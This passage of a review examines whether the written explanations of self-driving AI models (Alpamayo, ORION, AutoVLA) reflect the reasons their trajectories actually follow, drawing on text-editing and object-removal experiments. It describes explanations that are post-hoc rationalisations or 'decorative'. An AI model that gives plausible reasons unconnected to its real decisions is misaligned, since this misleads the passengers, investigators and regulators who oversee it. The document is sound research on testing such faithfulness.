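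Analysts should calculate the rates for each group, as a defender of the outcome-based view can reply, but somebody must first suspect that wheelchairs matter. Knowing what the network responds to is one way to find out. Outcomes are even less informative about a single manoeuvre. A hard stop for a shadow and a hard stop for a child may both end without harm, and we can tell which was reckless only by knowing the reason for each.

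### Do people do any better?

People are often wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by in a shop picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Likewise, a driver who sincerely says that she braked for a child may have braked because the car in front did.

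Professional training may not make moral judgements more reliable. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's.

In a 2019 paper on transparency, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of AI apply a double standard. Human decisions are opaque too, and people accept each other's explanations in terms of beliefs and goals without asking what happened in the brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought such explanations should generally be enough for machines as well.

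Nobody needs an explanation of every number in a self-driving car's network. A passenger or an investigator can use an answer like "for the pedestrian". People accept such answers from one another, but they still expect them to be true.

There are also reasons to check a machine's answers more carefully than a person's. Even when a driver is mistaken about why she braked, other people can predict fairly well that she would brake for a child in a dinosaur costume, because they share most of her psychology. The wolf classifier, by contrast, relied on something no person would have used. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that human drivers settle conflicts case by case, while automated vehicles must encode their trade-offs across the whole fleet. Unlike one driver's self-deception,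 a hidden rule in a shared model affects every car that uses it.

A stated reason is also easier to check in a machine than in a person. An engineer with access to a driving model can run it again on the same images with the pedestrian removed, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could not send a shopper back to the same table with no memory of her first choice.

The objection is still a good reason not to demand perfection. Human testimony is useful even though it is fallible, and a careful investigator checks a driver's account against the physical evidence. Investigators should check a car's stated reason in the same way before anyone bases an ethical judgement on it.

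### Tracking human reasons

Another approach starts from the people a machine is supposed to serve. "Meaningful human control" began as a principle in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans to stay in control of lethal force and responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven noticed that nobody had a detailed theory of what meaningful human control was, and proposed one that also covers self-driving cars.

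They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons. For example, an agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs his help, and agree that he ought to give it, but be unable to leave the house. His decision process does not respond to a reason he accepts.

To define "responds" more exactly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that someone knows a fact only if her belief follows it, meaning that she believes it when it is true and would not believe it if it were false. A thermometer follows the temperature of a room in the same way. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to follow the relevant facts like this, so that it detects a child in the road if and only if there is one. The system must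 also follow the relevant moral reasons of human beings, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did.

These humans may be designers, legislators or passengers as well as operators. The definition does not settle whose reasons are relevant, which is itself a moral decision. A system can also track bad reasons as well as good ones. A companion condition, "tracing", requires that people can trace the outcome back to at least one human who was in a position to take responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

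Tracking depends on what would change a car's behaviour, and therefore on its operative reasons, but it does not require the car to explain anything. A car could respond to all the right things while displaying a false caption every time. A car that braked for a shadow would fail at tracking even if it truthfully displayed that reason. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracking to be demonstrable and verifiable, and a false caption undermines this because it can persuade people that the car is tracking a reason it ignores.

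### The cyclist and the double yellow line

Lucas Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have tried to turn tracking into something engineers can use. Much of their work concerns one situation, in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road where solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty.

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including legal compliance, fairness, comfort and environmental responsibility. They then showed the experts the cyclist scene, with a passenger who had to be on time for an important meeting. Several thought the car should overtake, even if it had to cross the lines. Only one, the sole legal specialist, said explicitly that it should stay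 behind.

The experts generally put safety first and treated traffic law as a default that could give way to other considerations. But one expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind, to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another cited it as a reason to overtake, to avoid disrupting traffic. "For safety" would therefore explain almost nothing about either choice. The study defines reasons as considerations that justify an action, not as motives, so its 13 categories list what a car ought to respond to and do not show what any car does respond to.

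In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) took the next step by simulating an ordinary planner with an added supervisor. The supervisor continuously gives each of three parties a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres or stays that close for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score falls after 10 seconds stuck close behind the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner has to look for a new path, and it may temporarily lower the penalty for using the forbidden lane.

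Without the supervisor, the simulated car trailed the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

Suryana and colleagues count explainability among the benefits, and they are partly right. "The driver had waited too long" faithfully explains why this car reconsidered its plan, because crossing the threshold caused it to do so. But it does not explain the path the car then took, which the search algorithm chose using its own cost function.

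For comparing paths, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a score. In their experiment each party has one reason, so the formula reduces to

S(T) = B(w) · [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

F₁, F₂ and F₃ measure how well trajectory T suits the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, and the weights w₁ to w₃ add up to 1. The balance term B(w) shrinks as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if any party has no weight. It is the same for every trajectory, so under a given set of weights it cannot change which one scores highest unless it makes every score zero.

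Suryana and colleagues compared staying behind the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This is odd, given that the experts had put safety first, and it shows how much the ranking depends on the weights and on the formulas for each party's satisfaction. They acknowledge that they have no method for choosing the right weights, and that a police officer might regard crossing the line as simply illegal, whereas their formula deducts a little for each metre.

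They also suggest working backwards, from the trajectory that a car chose to the weights that could have produced it. Regulators could then examine a car's priorities without seeing its source code. Some invented scores show the difficulty:

| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Overtake | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

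If the driver and the cyclist share the remaining weight equally, staying behind wins only when the policymaker's weight is above two-thirds. A regulator who sees the car stay behind might conclude that it gives the law great weight. But the car may not have detected that the opposite lane was empty, in which case the inferred weights would be the regulator's own post-hoc rationalisation. The score is useful for judging whether a trajectory suits the people it affects, but it cannot show that the car chose the trajectory for their sake.

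*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) combines these studies with research on drivers, including interviews with Tesla users. Drivers tended to feel safe and trust the system when it braked and kept its distance as they expected. They often felt just as safe when it failed to do so, if the situation did not seem dangerous. A driver's sense of safety is therefore weak evidence that a car is tracking her reasons.

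A simulator experiment in the same dissertation compared two ways of sharing control between driver and car. Steering forces, reaction times and takeovers helped to identify moments when the two were working against each other, but Suryana could learn how responsible drivers felt only by asking them. Most participants were students or academics with little experience of automated cars, so other drivers may react differently.

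### What wrong explanations do to passengers

Drivers can miss a failure of tracking, and an explanation might help them notice it. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues studied how people react when the explanation is wrong. Participants judged an automated vehicle whose explanations were accurate, contained low-level errors or contained serious ones. They rated how comfortable they would be relying on the car, whether they would prefer to rely on it, how satisfied they were with the explanation and how confident they were in the car's driving. The analysis covers more than 5,000 ratings.

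*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports average scores for an experiment with the same three conditions and the same four outcomes. All four fell as the errors got worse. Two of them were:

| Average score | Accurate | Low error | High error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

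The standard errors were at most 0.11, so the differences are far larger than chance would explain. The fall in confidence is the more surprising result, because the car drove equally well in all three conditions and only the words differed.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, difficult driving also affected people's comfort more when the explanations contained low-level errors than when they were accurate. This extra effect disappeared with serious errors, apparently because the explanation was already bad enough to determine how comfortable people felt. For satisfaction, however, participants may have been more forgiving when the explanation was very poor and the driving was difficult.

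A wrong explanation is a good reason to lose confidence in the driving if the written reasoning controls the car's trajectory, because the same error could affect the next manoeuvre. If the car produces its text separately, the mistake may show only that the captioning is poor, and a passenger who takes over from a competent system because of it could make the journey more dangerous.

Participants could catch the errors because the stated reasons did not fit the driving they were judging. They would probably have accepted a false reason that did fit, because they had no way to compare it with the software's actual reasons.

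## Where do a driving model's explanations come from?

A network can drive without producing any text, so developers have to teach it to explain its driving. They train it on example sentences that people or other AI models wrote about recorded drives. Whether the network's explanations are related to its manoeuvres depends on what information it uses to generate them and whether the trajectory depends on the text.

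### Explanations tied to attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained one network to drive and another to explain the driving. The driving network took in dashcam frames and the car's own motion, and output an acceleration and a change of course. It divided the view into 240 regions and gave each region i an attention weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. It then drove from a weighted sum:

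y = Σ αᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the network's numerical description of region i. A region with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, so the weights show which parts of the image could have influenced the car.

The explaining network generated a description and a reason, such as "the car slows down" and "because the light is red". It received the driving network's output along with the images, so it always explained a decision the driving network had already made. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues called an explanation introspective if it drew on the driving network's internal state, and a rationalisation if it only justified the output.

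They built both kinds. In one introspective version, the explaining network used the driving network's attention weights directly. In another it had weights of its own, βᵢ, but training penalised it for looking elsewhere:

penalty = λ Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ/βᵢ)

λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the driving network gives a traffic light a weight of 0.8 and the car ahead 0.2. If the explaining network does the same, the sum is zero. If it weights them equally, the sum is 0.19, and if it swaps the weights, 0.83. The rationalising version had no penalty and could look anywhere. In one clip with a slow vehicle in front, the introspective versions mentioned that vehicle, while the rationalising version wrote that the car was turning right.

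Human judges rated explanations for 250 stretches of video. A majority of judges accepted 165 from the version with the penalty, 160 from the rationalising version and 156 from the version that shared the driving network's attention. These gaps are too small to rank the three. The judges could only assess plausibility, meaning whether an explanation suited the video. The researchers suggest that the shared attention may have confused the explaining network by including places where a stop sign could have been but wasn't.

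Attention is also only a partial guide to causes, because a region can have a high weight without affecting the steering. An earlier method by Kim and John Canny filtered out such regions and cut the highlighted area by about 60%, but the 2018 system did not use it. Its explanations were therefore based on regions that might have affected the driving network's decisions but did not necessarily do so.

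### Writing the reason first

Later systems produce the text before the manoeuvre. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace this change in *VLADriveBench*. Some researchers translated the sensor data into text and gave it to an unmodified language model to plan from. Others used a vision-language model to assist a conventional driving network, as in DriveVLM and Senna. Single models came later, such as EMMA, which writes a four-part rationale before its trajectory.

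When a model writes its reasoning before it chooses an action, the reasoning can influence the driving, which was impossible when the explaining network wrote last. But this order does not ensure any influence, and these models generally rely on it to link the reasoning to the driving, whereas the 2018 system used matched attention. Tang and colleagues surveyed 130 methods and found that reasoning in language was still the most common kind.

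### How Alpamayo-R1 gets from cameras to a trajectory

NVIDIA describes one of these models in detail in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The company later renamed the model Alpamayo 1. Its inputs are camera images, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation command. The paper's experiments used two front cameras. The released model uses four cameras by default, with four frames from each, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026).

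*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces Alpamayo 1's standing instruction to output its reasoning and then the trajectory. The language network first writes a "chain of causation", usually a single sentence. Manalu and colleagues give the example "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."

The action expert then produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each step of a tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. For the gentle stop at the crosswalk, the ideal output would be an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared for the first 50 steps and zero after that, with no curvature. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these numbers into positions.

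To find the numbers, the action expert starts from random noise and corrects it in small steps:

aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ · v(aₜ, o, reason)

Here aₜ is the current version of the plan, δ is the step size, o stands for the images and ego history, and v is the correction the expert has learned to make. If the right acceleration is −2 and the random starting value is +1, the ideal correction is −3. Ten steps of 0.1 × (−3) then bring the value from +1 to −2.

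The correction depends on o as well as on the reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that at every layer, the action expert can access everything the language network has stored about the images, ego history, prompt and written sentence. At the image size NVIDIA gives as an example, each image takes up 160 entries in this store, and a typical sentence takes up about 40. These numbers show how much the expert could use without the sentence, but not how much influence each has. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* describes the reasoning as "correctly reflected" in the trajectory, which the design makes possible but does not guarantee.

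The two outputs also have separate training objectives. The language network learns by predicting the next word of a reference explanation, and the action expert learns by reproducing the recorded path. NVIDIA prevents the expert's errors from changing the language network, so a bad trajectory does not train that network to write a more useful explanation.

The language network also learns to continue its sentence with a coded version of the trajectory, 128 symbols long, which encourages it to connect words with movements. But the car follows a trajectory from the action expert instead, because the expert needs less than 9 milliseconds to produce one, while the language network needs 222.

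The model takes 99 milliseconds to run, including 70 to write the explanation. A version that outputs only a trajectory takes 29, so a developer who wants the car to react faster has a reason to leave out the explanation.

### Whose reasons are in the training labels?

These models learn from sentences that describe other drivers. For the 2018 system, paid annotators watched 77 hours of dashcam video, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote what the driver was doing and why. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues acknowledged that these labels were post-hoc rationalisations, because the annotators had no access to the drivers' thoughts, but defended the labels as typical causes of human driving.

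NVIDIA's team found three faults in later collections of this kind. Some labels were vague ("be cautious"), some listed background facts such as sunny weather, and some cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted, because the labeller had seen the whole video. Their own procedure tries to remove these faults:

1. Choose a key moment, typically half a second before the driver starts to brake, steer or accelerate.
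2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and note anything that might affect the driver's decision.
3. Watch the next six seconds, and discard the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe.
4. Choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15, such as "yield" or "lane change".
5. Write a sentence that links the decision to the causes noted in step 2.

A different annotator checks each label, and experienced auditors review 10 to 20% of them.

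Most labels come from AI models such as GPT-5, which follow a similar procedure. The models receive the video along with the car's trajectory, speed and basic movements ("gentle decelerate", "steer left"). The paper's training set has 700,000 labelled clips. NVIDIA considers it essential for people to verify about a tenth of the data. Outsiders can inspect far fewer labels, because NVIDIA has published 2,077 human-verified ones.

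NVIDIA checked the quality of the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered whether the decision was right, whether the causes were present and whether they explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. On this test, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. But neither GPT-5 nor the human evaluators knew what the driver had been thinking, so the check shows only that the labels are sensible readings of the video.

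The procedure keeps future events out of the label, but the labeller still chooses causes to fit a manoeuvre whose outcome they already know. If a driver brakes near a pedestrian because a phone has rung, the label will probably mention the pedestrian. Discarding clips of illegal and unsafe driving also removes many in which the driver's real reason was a bad one.

One of NVIDIA's checking rules covers cases where either of two causes would be enough to explain the driver's action. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the annotator should name the stopped car, not the light. The rule makes the labels consistent, but the driver may have been reacting to the light. A network trained on such labels will learn to mention the stopped car even if its own braking depends on the light.

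The label gives a plausible reason for a driver's action, and the network learns to write what a labeller would have written about the scene. No step in this process examines how the network makes its own decision. If the network relies on a shortcut, such as continuing to slow because the car is already slowing, its training data contains few if any explanations that describe that shortcut.

Explanation labels can still make a model drive better. On difficult scenes, NVIDIA compared a model trained on trajectories alone with one trained on trajectories and explanations. Each model proposed six paths, and the one closest to the human driver's had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.994 metres without explanations and 0.868 metres with them. The written sentence may have guided the path, but training on explanations may also have taught the network which objects matter, which would help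 even if the action expert ignored the sentence. Tang and colleagues think written reasoning may be most useful during training.

Newer tools make it easy to produce a reason after the fact. Alpamayo 2 Super can label clips automatically, by default using the car's future trajectory. For clips without a recorded trajectory, NVIDIA shows developers how to have the model predict one and then feed it back in as the "observed" future. The model can therefore write one explanation before a trajectory and another after it. The later explanation is a post-hoc rationalisation because the path already exists when the model writes it. It may be useful as training data, but it would be a mistake to present it as the model's reason for choosing that path.

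The Chinese technology company ByteDance used a similar method for its driving model, described in *UniUGP* (2025). Developers gave an existing vision-language model the car's future path and prompted it to produce reasoning that fitted that path. People then corrected the results.

### A reward for matching words and movements

NVIDIA's researchers knew that imitating labels was not enough. After that stage, their model sometimes wrote that the car would stop and then drive on, but planned a trajectory that never moved off again. They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at the same scene and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt consists of a sentence and a trajectory. Its advantage is its reward minus the average for the group:

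Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

One part of the reward is for consistency. A program converts the trajectory into basic movements, another step extracts the intended behaviour from the sentence, and a set of rules compares the two. This part is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise, including when the sentence names no recognisable decision.

Suppose the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and plans a gentle, straight stop, which earns a reward of 1. Writing "slow down for the parked van" and planning the same stop also earns 1, because this reward compares only the written behaviour with the planned behaviour. If the model writes "stop" but plans to continue, it can earn the reward on a later attempt either by planning a stop or by writing "continue".

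Another part of the reward depends on the reasoning. A separate AI model is given the camera images from the key moment, the reference label and the new sentence, and scores the sentence from 0 to 5. A 5 means the behaviour and causes fully match the label, and a 0 means the sentence is unrelated or opposite. The driving model is also rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly.

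NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with 500 million parameters:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

The advertised 45% gain in reasoning quality is the rise from 3.1 to 4.5 in another AI model's rating of how closely the sentences matched the labels. The 37% gain in consistency is the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. If that score is the average of the 0-or-1 reward, the words and movements still disagreed in about 15 of every 100 cases. Neither figure measures whether the stated cause affected the trajectory.

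In the model trained with the reasoning reward alone, explanations improved by nearly half on the grader's scale, but their agreement with the car's movements fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Training a model to give better reasons can therefore make them less reliable as a guide to what the car will do.

The consistency reward corrected this, and the trajectories also moved closer to the human drivers'. This is an improvement, but agreement between the decision and the trajectory is only one of the five comparisons in Foutter and colleagues' test of behavioural faithfulness. The gains also don't apply to every Alpamayo model. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only by imitation, and reinforcement learning came with version 1.5.

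### Three ways to connect text and trajectory

**The text comes before the trajectory.** AutoVLA writes out its reasoning and then continues with codes for movements, so the text is always an input to the trajectory. But the images are inputs too, and the model may have learned to rely on the images alone.

Some early systems gave a language model only a written description of the scene. This lost some precision but gave a stronger guarantee about the planner's inputs, because any information it had about a pedestrian had to come from the text. Even so, the reason the planner wrote down for a manoeuvre could differ from the one that led to it.

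**Text and trajectory come from shared features.** In ByteDance's model, one part of the network produces the text and another the trajectory, and the two exchange information as they work. *UniUGP* gives the training objective as a weighted sum of errors:

L = 0.3 L(text) + 0.5 L(trajectory) + 0.2 L(video)

The last term is there because the model also generates video of what may happen next. None of the three terms, as the paper defines them, compares the text with the trajectory. The design gives both parts access to the same information, but they may use different pieces of it.

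An explanation from such a model can still be true. If both the text and the braking depend on the network's detection of a pedestrian, "slowing for the pedestrian" gives the real reason, even though the sentence didn't affect the braking. But the text could depend on the pedestrian while the braking depends on the car's own past motion. Training error could be equally low in both cases.

Alpamayo combines this arrangement with the previous one, because its action expert receives both the written sentence and the features that produced it. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the sentence and found that its meaning affected the path in version 1.5, though how much depended on what the cameras showed.

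**The reasoning becomes a planning signal.** ORION answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right decision, then compresses the result into a "planning token", a list of numbers that its planner uses. The design guarantees that the token reaches the planner, but not that it means the same as the text. The token can add or lose information, and nobody can check this by reading the numbers. In the same study, ORION's text usually agreed with its driving, but its path did not depend on what the words meant.

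Some developers have removed the text from the process altogether. OneVL replaces written reasoning with six internal positions, four visual and two linguistic. Tang and colleagues report that it scored 88.84 on a planning test and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. If a system like this later shows a passenger a written explanation, someone will have to check separately whether it describes what the internal positions contained.

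## Does the written reasoning steer the car?

The only way to tell the imaginary Models A and B apart was to overwrite their text and see whether the car still braked. Researchers have run the same kind of test on real driving models.

Four studies from 2026 examined the link between written reasoning and driving, and their results look contradictory. Two found that editing the text changed the path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, while another found that it made no difference. For the earlier Alpamayo-R1, one study reported that the car's sideways movement always matched its explanation, and another that it matched about half the time. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

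### Five ways to edit a sentence

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 on recorded drives. They used five edits:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with dots of the same length
- swapping in a decision sentence from another scene
- rewriting the decision, so that "nudge left" around a stopped truck becomes "nudge right"
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a clear road

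A network may react to any change of wording, even a harmless one. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase with the same meaning, and subtracted its effect:

effect of edit = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the edit's effect is counted as 0.6 metres. A negative result means the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did. For scale, the researchers also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved.

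| Effect in metres | Deleted | Dots | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

The figures for ORION come from DriveLM, a public set of annotated city scenes, and the others from 349 driving events that NVIDIA published.

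Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. These changes moved its path 14 to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its sentence moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. A correct sentence therefore seems to add little to what the images already supply, but a false one can move the path away from what the images indicate.

Averaged across AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the written reasoning or replacing it with dots moved the path by 15.7% of the camera effect, while changing its meaning moved the path by 3.3%. AutoVLA showed the same pattern when Manalu and colleagues repeated the test on DriveLM. The models were probably never trained on empty explanations, so they may have reacted more strongly to missing text only because it was unfamiliar.

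Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found in *ReactBench-AD* that AutoVLA produced the same generic reasoning for every scene they gave it. This is another reason to doubt that its text gives the real reasons for its driving, because text that is the same for every scene cannot explain why the car brakes in one and drives on in another.

Even Alpamayo-1.5's response is small, given that the edits often reverse a decision. For the car approaching the crosswalk at 10 metres per second, holding speed and stopping gently differed by 4.7 metres over three seconds. An average effect of 0.64 metres could mean that every path shifts a little, or that about one path in seven changes completely to match the new text and the rest don't change.

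### Which way does the path move?

These distances do not show whether a path moved in the direction the words implied. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber's self-driving lab tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research. They put ORION and the two Alpamayo models on empty streets and replaced their reasoning with text about obstacles that weren't there.

The researchers first checked the procedure by taking out each model's own text and putting it back. This "self-splice" left Alpamayo's planned paths unchanged and ORION's within two millimetres of the original, so any larger change after inserting different text had to come from that text.

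The text affected ORION's planned path, but its meaning did not. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. The passage shortened the planned path at 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling its words into nonsense produced almost the same result, with a shorter path at 81.4% of steps and an average reduction of 0.43 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's descriptions of that street, nearly doubled the average reduction to 0.85 metres.

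The original passage concluded that the car should keep its speed and follow the lane. But passages that described a pedestrian, an animal or a red light and ended with an instruction to stop made the car go faster. It averaged more than 8 metres per second with these passages, compared with 6.5 with its own text.

Alpamayo-1.5's path changed in the expected direction. A sentence telling it to stop for a pedestrian in the lane shortened its path by 0.35 metres over two seconds, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 metres. On a second street, the path changed in the same directions.

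These are weak responses to an instruction to stop. Gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, would shorten a two-second path by 4 metres, and the pedestrian sentence shortened it by less than a tenth of that. The effect grew when the simulated car drove along each new path and received the same sentence again at the next step, because each plan then started from a lower speed. After 5.9 seconds, the pedestrian sentence had left the car 15 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, and the stationary-car sentence had left it 20 metres behind.

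For Alpamayo-R1 the shifts were only 4 to 7 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues credit the difference to Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between words and movements. That is plausible, but they also describe Alpamayo-1.5 as having a stronger language network and more training data. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in their final training. Unless Manalu and colleagues are right, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the stronger network and extra data.

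### How much does the simulator exaggerate?

CARLA suits ORION, which was trained on data from it. The Alpamayo models were trained on real roads, so simulated streets differ from their training data. If the models get less useful information from the images, they may rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their Alpamayo figures as upper limits. They expect the effects to go in the same direction elsewhere, because the design gives the part that plans the path access to the written reasoning.

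Theodoridis and colleagues provide a useful check because they used real scenes close to Alpamayo's training data. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the images of 1,045 recorded drives, at a point on the road the car was about to reach. Each edited scene differed from the original only in the pixels of the object and its shadow. They measured how often the planned path avoided a collision.

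With an object two seconds ahead, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's sentence with an order for an immediate stop raised that rate by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object. Text telling the car to accelerate lowered it. So the text also changes the car's plan in the expected direction on real images. But even with the order to stop, Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path that led to a collision in more than half of the scenes.

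This test may understate the text's influence in scenes with pedestrians. In most of those scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 had already written that it should slow or stop, so the new sentence only made an existing instruction firmer. Theodoridis and colleagues also swapped sentences between the original and edited scenes, which avoids this problem. When the object was visible, the sentence written for it led to safer paths than the sentence written for the empty road, but having the object in view helped more than having the sentence about it.

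Cercola, Luo and colleagues similarly conclude in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) that the hazard appears in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning but has little influence on its braking.

The result for Alpamayo-1.5 may not hold for its successor, Alpamayo 2. In the same collision test, none of the replacement sentences changed Alpamayo 2's collision rate by more than 2.6 percentage points. Its paths may have shifted without changing whether it collided, but anyone who uses its explanations would need to test them separately.

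### The scene in which nothing moved

Chembu and colleagues go further and conclude that written reasoning is "functionally decorative" for the driving models they probed. They rely on two kinds of evidence, but neither is strong enough to overturn the text-editing results.

One study compared 13 models, ten built for driving and three general-purpose. Each model answered questions about causes, such as whether a car would still have proceeded if the light had been red, and also planned paths through ordinary scenes. Accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to error in the planned paths, with a correlation of −0.1. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from NVIDIA, answered the most questions correctly (70.6%) but ranked fifth in planning. The best planner, UniDrive-VLA, had an average error of 0.68 metres and ranked seventh on the questions.

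A correlation across models does not show what happens inside any one of them. A model could understand causes poorly and still follow its own reasoning faithfully, just as a driver can act on a mistaken belief. The estimate is also very imprecise because it comes from only 13 models. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction.

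Chembu and colleagues also described a changed scene to the models in words and asked for a new path. ORION gave essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 34%. These results help show how models handle a hypothetical question, but the cameras still showed the original scene, and it is often sensible to ignore a description that contradicts the cameras.

The other piece of evidence is a text-editing test like those of Manalu and Nguyen, but on a single scene. The car is accelerating through a green light at an open intersection. Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 five substitute explanations:

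- a pedestrian is approaching
- the light has turned red, so brake at once
- accelerate through
- turn left
- turn right

The path stayed the same for all five, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the ego history. OpenREAD, another driving model, started to follow the substitute text once it had no camera images.

One clear scene cannot outweigh tests on hundreds of others. A small effect is also hard to spot by looking for a spread between plotted paths. The most puzzling result came from hiding the images and ego history. With so little other input, a planner that can use the text at all should react to it, but this one didn't. The same thing would happen if the substitute text never reached the planner.

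*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes such a failure. An attempt to shift a driving model's attention changed the model's path but never its written reasoning. An audit then showed that the software had not applied the shift to any of the steps that write the reasoning. When a test finds no effect, the researchers need to show that their change was applied. For Alpamayo-1.5, however, other groups have shown that changed text can reach the model and alter its path.

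### Taking the object out of the picture

Editing the written reasoning shows whether it affects how the car drives, but not whether it depends on what is in the scene. To test that, Manalu and colleagues took the object a model had named as its reason, such as a pedestrian or a truck, and erased it from every camera view, along with its shadows and reflections. The model then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path. After checking the edited images by hand, they had 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

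None of the new explanations still cited the missing object as present or relevant. So when one of these models mentions a truck, the mention depends on a truck being in the images and is not just a stock phrase.

The planned path did not always change when the written reasoning did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but planned nearly the same path. Manalu and colleagues describe such cases but do not report how common they are.

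They also left the ego history (the record of the truck's own recent motion) unchanged, so some paths may have stayed the same because they continued a manoeuvre the truck had already started.

A change in the path also wouldn't prove that the explanation caused it, because the truck could have affected the text and the path separately.

### Do the words match the movement?

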